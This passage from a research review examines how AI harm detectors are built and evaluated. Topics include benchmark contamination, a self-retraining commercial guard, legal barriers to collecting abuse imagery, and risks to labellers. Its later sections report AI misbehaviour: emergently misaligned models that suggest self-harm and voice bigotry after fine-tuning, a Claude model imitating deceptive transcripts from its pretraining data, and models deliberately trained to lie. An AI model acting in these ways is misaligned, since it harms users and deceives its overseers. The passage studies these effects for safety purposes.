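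Wider comparisons of prompted and fine-tuned models have had mixed results. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) cites work in which prompted models matched fine-tuned ones on some hate-speech benchmarks, but also a study of 16 text-classification datasets in which fine-tuned models did better on most tasks than larger models prompted with a few examples.

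CourtGuard also takes more compute than a small trained guard. With two rounds of debate, it needs five responses from a language model for every text it judges, while the small guard needs one. A team could use a description to generate training examples and then train a small guard on them. Applying the policy would then take much less compute, but the team would have to repeat the process whenever the policy changed.

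None of these studies compares how well the same guard detects a new category of harm when given a description alone, examples alone, or both. That comparison would show how many examples a good description can replace.

### Public benchmarks and newly written prompts

Benchmark scores may be poor predictors of how a guard will handle new material. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that the accuracy of Qwen3Guard 8B, the best overall of ten guards, fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 newly written ones.

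Contamination is one possible cause, since the guard may have been trained on the public prompts or close copies of them. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove this. The new prompts were also harder, because their harmful purpose was less explicit, and Young may have favoured styles that seemed likely to succeed. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. Qwen3Guard's fall is far larger than that, but the ranking of guards on the new prompts is unreliable.

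About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. This difference alone can make a guard that rarely flags anything score worse on the new set. Llama Guard 3 8B's score fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but its totals imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so it was about equally poor on both. The same calculation confirms that Qwen3Guard did worse on the new set, where it caught between 29% and 36% of harmful prompts, down from about 90% on the public set.

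Small private tests can be just as misleading. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report an F1 of 0.92 for their company's detector on 50 private prompts written by a language model. In a separate blind test on 200 public prompts, the detector's AUROC was 0.747. F1 and AUROC aren't directly comparable, but an AUROC of 0.747 is modest. Neves and colleagues describe the 50-prompt test as a feasibility check and say that it may repeat publicly known attacks. They also cite Fomin (2026), who found that testing on a random split of the data can give an AUROC up to 0.084 higher than testing on a dataset left out of training entirely.

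### A guard that retrains in production

Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, has used a largely automatic system since April 2026 to update the guard model it sells. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. The guard is a small language model, with 1.7 billion parameters, that labels each conversation as harmful or harmless.

Customers discover most new categories of harm. A bank, for example, might find that the guard is letting through requests for help with gambling. Sangfor's system also searches live traffic for categories that nobody has reported.

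1. A program converts each conversation x into a list of numbers, φ(x), that represents its meaning. It then finds the ten most similar conversations in the guard's training data and calculates the average distance to them:

s(x) = (1/10) × Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))), summed over the ten nearest training conversations x′

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a conversation very similar to the training data scores close to 0.

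2. The program keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training conversations do when it compares each of those with the rest.
3. It groups similar conversations together and passes on any group with at least 30 members. Staff then decide whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise.

The score works much like a benign-only detector's, except that its reference data includes known harms. Unfamiliar text will raise it even if the text is harmless. False alarms matter less here because they only give staff a group of conversations to review and don't block any customer. The search can't find a harm that appears in fewer than 30 similar conversations. Ming and colleagues' ablation study, which tests parts of the system separately, doesn't cover the novelty score, so it is unclear how often the search finds a harm before a customer does.

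After confirming a new category, staff write a description of it and attach at least 30 examples. Three language models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1) imitate the examples while varying the topic and framing within the category. They produce about 4,000 conversations, roughly 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless in each of Chinese and English.

All the harmless conversations are about the same topic as the harmful ones. For gambling, a harmful request for a betting strategy might be paired with a harmless request for material that discourages betting. Otherwise the guard could learn to flag every mention of gambling, including requests for help quitting. This would be a shortcut like the one in Karne's experiment on directness. When the threat is a new way of disguising requests, Sangfor's system also applies the disguise to harmless requests.

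Another program checks the labels against the staff's description. The current guard then judges each conversation eight times. The system keeps all the conversations that the guard gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some easier ones, which leaves between 50% and 70% of the batch. A new guard trains on these conversations and all the earlier batches, starting from the base model, so that it keeps what previous versions learned. It goes into service if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and its score on each earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points.

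From April to June 2026, Sangfor identified 15 new threats the guard needed to handle, and the system dealt with 14. The exception involved a language with little training data, in which the generating models wrote poor examples. An update took about 16 hours, or 24 if the guard needed an extra stage of training, including about two hours of staff time. The company's manual process had taken 40 to 90 hours.

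Ming and colleagues give detailed results for six of the threats. Three of these were new categories of harm, and the table shows F1 scores for those three.

| New category | Best outside guard, without retraining | Sangfor's guard in March | Sangfor's guard just before training on the category | Sangfor's guard just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about which country a territory belongs to | 27 | 22 | 25 | 99 |
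| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 89 | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 84 | 52 | 60 | 99 |

On gambling, recall rose from 43% in March to 99%, and the false positive rate fell from 18% to 1.5%.

Training the guard on earlier threats did little to help it with later ones. Training on three other new threats before the gambling update gave it only 16% of its eventual gain on gambling. The equivalent figures were 4% for territorial claims and 24% for physical harm. Each category needed its own examples or at least a description, though Ming and colleagues didn't test descriptions alone.

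The territorial category largely reflects policy. Sangfor's categories follow the content rules of the jurisdiction where it deploys the guard, and a guard built for other rules is unlikely to flag a statement about a border. The outside guards used their standard prompts, so their low scores don't show how they would score if their prompts described the rule.

People who helped build the product ran these tests, mostly on the company's own traffic. Ming and colleagues kept the starting examples out of the test sets, which they have released, but a test on the same customers' conversations is still fairly easy. They also reproduced published attacks for the three new disguises, and the final guard scored between 92 and 97 on these. The three new categories had no outside benchmark.

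The 16 to 24 hours also exclude the time before anyone notices a new harm. Staff must confirm every new threat, partly to stop attackers from feeding the system misleading examples, and by then the guard may have been letting the harm through for weeks. A bank can recognise gambling requests in its own logs, but the update never starts if a harm is rare and nobody recognises it.

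## The dangers and legal limits of collecting harmful examples

Sangfor's system needs at least 30 real examples of a new threat before it can generate thousands more. A bank can collect 30 requests for gambling advice from its own logs, and reading them harms nobody. But a developer who saved 30 images of child sexual abuse would commit a crime in most countries. Examples of other harms can distress the people who label them or help an attacker who steals them, and some may change the behaviour of a model trained on them.

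### Images that most developers may not hold

*Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) keeps most organisations from accessing it. They therefore can't train detectors on it, and there is no public benchmark for comparing detectors. The paper comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology.

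A developer can also end up with such images by accident. In 2023, Stanford researchers identified more than 1,000 abuse images through LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of web images that developers had used to train image generators. The list's maintainers took it offline.

Synthetic examples don't solve the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that making or possessing child sexual abuse images is illegal in Britain however they were produced, even if the child is invented. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a program adapted to generate them, punishable by up to five years in prison, though this part is not yet in force. The Act includes a defence for people working to prevent or detect crime, but it applies only to the new offence and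 not to the older laws that cover the images themselves.

The main alternative is hash matching. The police or another authorised body calculates a short code, called a hash, from each confirmed image and shares the list of codes. A platform does the same for every upload and looks for a match, so it never needs a copy of the original images. Changing a single pixel completely changes a cryptographic hash, but perceptual hashes can still match after resizing and small edits.

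British police keep a database of millions of known abuse files. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, border officers can check a phone against it in about 15 seconds, and an alert doesn't show them the image. The government acknowledges in the factsheet that the scan misses anything not yet in the database. Hash matching therefore depends entirely on examples already collected and hardly generalises beyond them. This matters more now that offenders can easily generate new material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports abuse images, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025.

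### Training a detector on images its developers can't see

Finding new images requires a classifier, which British law may soon require. In November 2026 the regulator Ofcom finalised rules that would make large platforms detect uncatalogued abuse material, but only in public posts. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. The rules also extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. Many companies would then have to detect material that they can't use to build or test a detector.

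Thorn therefore works through partners that the law allows to store and review the images. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children has US federal authorisation to handle the material. When one of Thorn's models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for a partner's feedback, which slows development.

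This arrangement gives the detector real training examples, but it makes errors hard to diagnose. Von Klinski and colleagues improved their lie detector after finding that other probes failed to distinguish honesty from obedience. An engineer who can't look at the misclassified images would find it much harder to notice a similar flaw.

A developer without such a partner could train one classifier to recognise children and another to recognise nudity, using legal images for both, and flag images that score highly on both. This would probably produce false alarms on family beach photographs, and would miss abuse that involves no nudity. Written requests raise a similar problem. Kale and colleagues note that guidelines and red-team prompts may not reflect how offenders write, and conclude that accurate classifiers need data from real offenders.

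### Permission to test image generators

The law has also prevented developers from checking whether their own image generators can produce this material. The UK Government's November 2025 *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* acknowledges that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they try. Industry guidance such as Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* advises testers to imitate real offenders while staying within the law, which is very hard when a successful test creates an illegal image.

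The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law in April 2026. Since 29 June it has allowed ministers to create a legal defence for testers they authorise. The defence depends on further regulations, which ministers do not appear to have made yet. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. AISI is helping to design safeguards that would stop images from leaking and protect the researchers' wellbeing.

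Even then, the defence may be of little use to people building detectors. It covers activities carried out "in the course of, or in connection with" testing whether a technology can create prohibited material. The Act doesn't specify whether a tester could keep the resulting images to train a filter. An earlier version of the clause mentioned retaining information from tests, but the final version does not.

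In September 2025, Mithani found no US federal protection for such tests. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its state law, but a tester there could still face federal charges. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, has proposed an exemption limited to a company's employees and contractors, which would make it harder for offenders to pose as safety researchers. Newser reports that Pfefferkorn repeated the proposal after a scandal over images made by xAI's Grok. Congress does not appear to have passed such an exemption.

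Other American bills deal with related problems. Senators Cornyn and Kim introduced one in July 2025 on child sexual abuse images in AI training data. It would fund research on automated detection and protect companies that follow its guidelines in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. Another Senate bill, *S. 3023*, would limit the liability of some organisations that store the material for the police.

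### Harm to the people who label examples

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American content moderators, who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The settlement doesn't prove that the work made any particular moderator ill, but Kale and colleagues say the mental harm from exposure to child sexual abuse material is well documented among moderators, police and data labellers.

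Labelling text to train a detector can be distressing too. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers at the outsourcing company Sama in Kenya had labelled descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide so that OpenAI could build a detector for toxic text. They took home less than $2 an hour. All four workers interviewed by the magazine said the work had left them mentally scarred, and Sama ended the contract eight months early. Making a training set can therefore harm people who are never mentioned in the paper about it, though four interviews are too few to establish how common such harm was.

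Developers now use language models for much of this work. Sangfor, for example, uses them to generate and check new training conversations. People therefore have to read far less harmful text, but someone still has to check the labels because AI judges and human annotators sometimes disagree.

Machine labelling could also worsen the mix of material people review, because if software handles the easy cases, they might spend the whole day on the most ambiguous or extreme ones. Review tools can blur images, but Kale and colleagues write that measuring how well such features protect people will require studies with the companies involved. They also list the effect of AI-generated abuse images on red-teamers as an open question. They expect human red-teaming to remain necessary, because image generators are especially vulnerable to unfamiliar prompts and offenders find new methods quickly.

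A smaller training set can also protect people. Hopkins and colleagues' lie detectors and the probe in Anthropic's newer system both gained little from the later part of their training data, so a team that measures performance as it labels can stop early. The team also needs to test on unfamiliar kinds of harm, because detecting them may require different examples.

### Datasets and detectors that could help an attacker

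A collection of dangerous technical answers accurate enough to train a good detector could also help someone plan an attack. The detector itself can be dangerous too. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with a toxicity predictor they had built to make drugs safer by steering a drug-design program away from poisonous molecules. For a security conference, they reversed this so that the program favoured toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons.

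How much a detector reveals depends on its design. A linear probe is a list of weights, so it reveals little about how to carry out an attack. The "canary" model that Chen, Tucker and colleagues trained on harmful documents is a language model, and anyone who obtained it could use it to write more such documents. It therefore needs about as much protection as the documents themselves. Even a score can help an attacker who has unlimited access to it, because they can keep rewording a request until the score drops.

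Some researchers deal with this by publishing only less dangerous material. WMDP, released in 2024, is a set of multiple-choice questions used to estimate whether a model has knowledge that would help someone make weapons. Its developers removed questions they considered too sensitive and asked about related knowledge instead. They published the questions, but researchers must apply for access to a collection of biology papers for experiments on removing such knowledge from models.

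Secrecy makes detectors harder to evaluate because outsiders can't check the labels in a private dataset or look for shortcuts in it. Feng and colleagues found one such shortcut, refusal wording, in WildGuardMix, which they could analyse because the data was public. A company that keeps its dataset private could let a few outside researchers inspect it on the company's computers, which would allow some checking without creating more copies.

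### Whether learning to label bad behaviour makes a model misbehave

Training a model on harmful examples can also make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security holes. According to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), the models then suggested self-harm and expressed racist and sexist views. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, and it was strongest in large models such as GPT-4o and much weaker in smaller ones.

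Emergent misalignment doesn't depend on whether the model has had safety training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a helpful-only version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect answers became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did after the same training. Further training can reverse the misalignment, at least in the trivia and coding experiments in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026).

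Training a detector differs from Betley's experiment, in which each training step made the model more likely to write insecure code. When developers train a guard model, the harmful text is normally part of the input, and training only makes the model more likely to give the correct verdict. If the model learns to label insecure code as insecure, it is learning to give an honest and helpful answer.

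Some indirect evidence suggests that this difference matters. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user said the code was for a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so exposure to insecure code, and even practice in writing it, was not enough to cause broad misalignment.

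Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the format of the training data changed the size of the effect considerably. They also found that the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more evil when the test question was closer to the average training example in the original model's representation. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A prompt that asks for a one-word verdict on a transcript is probably far from an ordinary user's question. If the pattern also holds for labelling, any harmful effect should be weak in ordinary conversations but could be stronger when the model reviews other agents' work.

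No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. One could fine-tune one copy of a model to write insecure code and another to label the same code correctly, then ask both copies the questions that Betley and colleagues used. A third copy, trained on wrong labels, would be worth including because training on incorrect answers can cause emergent misalignment, and a guard model trained on wrong labels learns to give incorrect answers about harm. Occasional labelling mistakes may well be harmless, but a dataset in which one kind of harm is consistently labelled safe seems riskier.

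The risk also depends on the type of detector. Fitting a probe leaves the underlying model unchanged, so it can't cause emergent misalignment. A separate guard model that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" might become less accurate, but it can't give a user dangerous advice. Emergent misalignment is a bigger concern for Martin and Roger's proposal to include classification data in a general model's training, because the same model would also talk to users and act as an agent. It is the biggest concern for models that developers train to misbehave, such as Cooney and colleagues' 13 models trained to lie or a model fine-tuned to write attacks. Their training is much closer to what Betley and colleagues studied, so developers should keep them away from users.

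### Text about misaligned AI in pretraining

A model might also learn to misbehave from text about AI systems that misbehave. In 2026, Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tested this "self-fulfilling misalignment" by pretraining models of 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

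Labelled examples of AI misbehaviour could have this effect if they enter another model's pretraining data. A guard model fine-tuned on a deceptive transcript learns to predict its label. But if the developer also publishes the transcript and another company collects it from the web for pretraining, that company's model learns to predict the deceptive text itself, possibly without the label. In a similar case, Anthropic reported in 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes acted like the deceptive AI in transcripts from the company's own research, which had entered the model's pretraining data.

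Publishers can reduce this risk by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that other developers can use to identify and exclude the file. This only works if the developers look for the string and nobody removes it when copying the data. Putting the dataset behind a login protects it better against automated collection.

Removing all discussion of misaligned AI from pretraining would make a model less useful for safety research and probably a worse monitor. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept harmful web text but rewrote some of it and marked unsafe passages with a special tag. Together with examples of refusals and a safety filter, this reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss of performance on general tasks. The attacks tested whether the model would produce harmful content, so the result doesn't show that tags prevent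 self-fulfilling misalignment. But similar markers also helped probes separate safe from harmful text in the experiment by Sam and colleagues, so tagging may suit a developer who wants one model to behave well and monitor well.

### The cost of withholding examples

Refusing to collect harmful examples can also hurt people, because a weaker detector lets more harm through. If customers sent Sangfor's guard 10,000 requests for help with gambling a year, the retrained version would stop about 5,600 more of them than the March version, mostly because of the gambling examples in its training data. Those examples would be little use to a criminal, so there is little reason to withhold them.

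The calculation is different for a detailed weapons protocol. Attempts may be so rare that better recall would stop few of them, though each one could matter enormously. A leak could help many attackers, and nobody could undo it. The chance of a leak also grows with the number of organisations that hold the data. If each had an independent 1% chance of losing it in a given year, the annual risk of at least one leak would be 5% with five organisations and 39% with 50.

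Teams can choose between several ways of passing on information about a harm:

| Option | Main danger | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset shared with approved researchers | Any recipient could leak it, and more people see the material | Highest, because developers can study individual errors |
| Training at an authorised body | Few people see the material, but its staff still do | High, though development is slow and errors are hard to study |
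| Activations or other measurements, without the text | Someone might reconstruct part of the text | Potentially high, but tied to one model or set of measurements |
| Milder stand-ins | Low if the stand-in is chosen well | Uncertain, because the detector may not transfer |
| Written description | Lowest if it leaves out technical detail | Good when the model already knows the concept, weaker otherwise |

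Malware researchers already share the EMBER collections, which describe each program with a long list of numbers. Developers can train a detector on these numbers without the risk of infecting a computer. An authorised body could do the same for dangerous text by running it through a model and releasing only the model's activations and the labels. Developers could then train a probe without reading the text.

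Activations may still reveal the text they came from, though. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues trained a program to reconstruct text from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. Releasing one averaged vector per document would reveal less than releasing activations for every token, but it might also make a worse detector. The authorised body would have to repeat the process whenever the developer changed models. For very dangerous material, it would be safer for that body to fit the probe itself and release only the probe's weights.

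Milder stand-ins are easier to share, and some work well, as Martin and Roger's cyberattack conversations did. But a team with no real examples might not know which stand-in to choose. It could ask an authorised body to test classifiers built with different stand-ins against the real material and report only each classifier's recall and false positive rate.

Stand-ins can also help test image generators. Thorn suggests that a generator able to produce both children and nude adults could combine the two. The computer scientist Elissa Redmiles told Mithani about a harmless test of this, in which researchers removed about 94% of the training images of a concept such as children. The model could still produce a child wearing glasses. The researchers showed, without creating an illegal image, that incomplete filtering can leave a model able to combine concepts.
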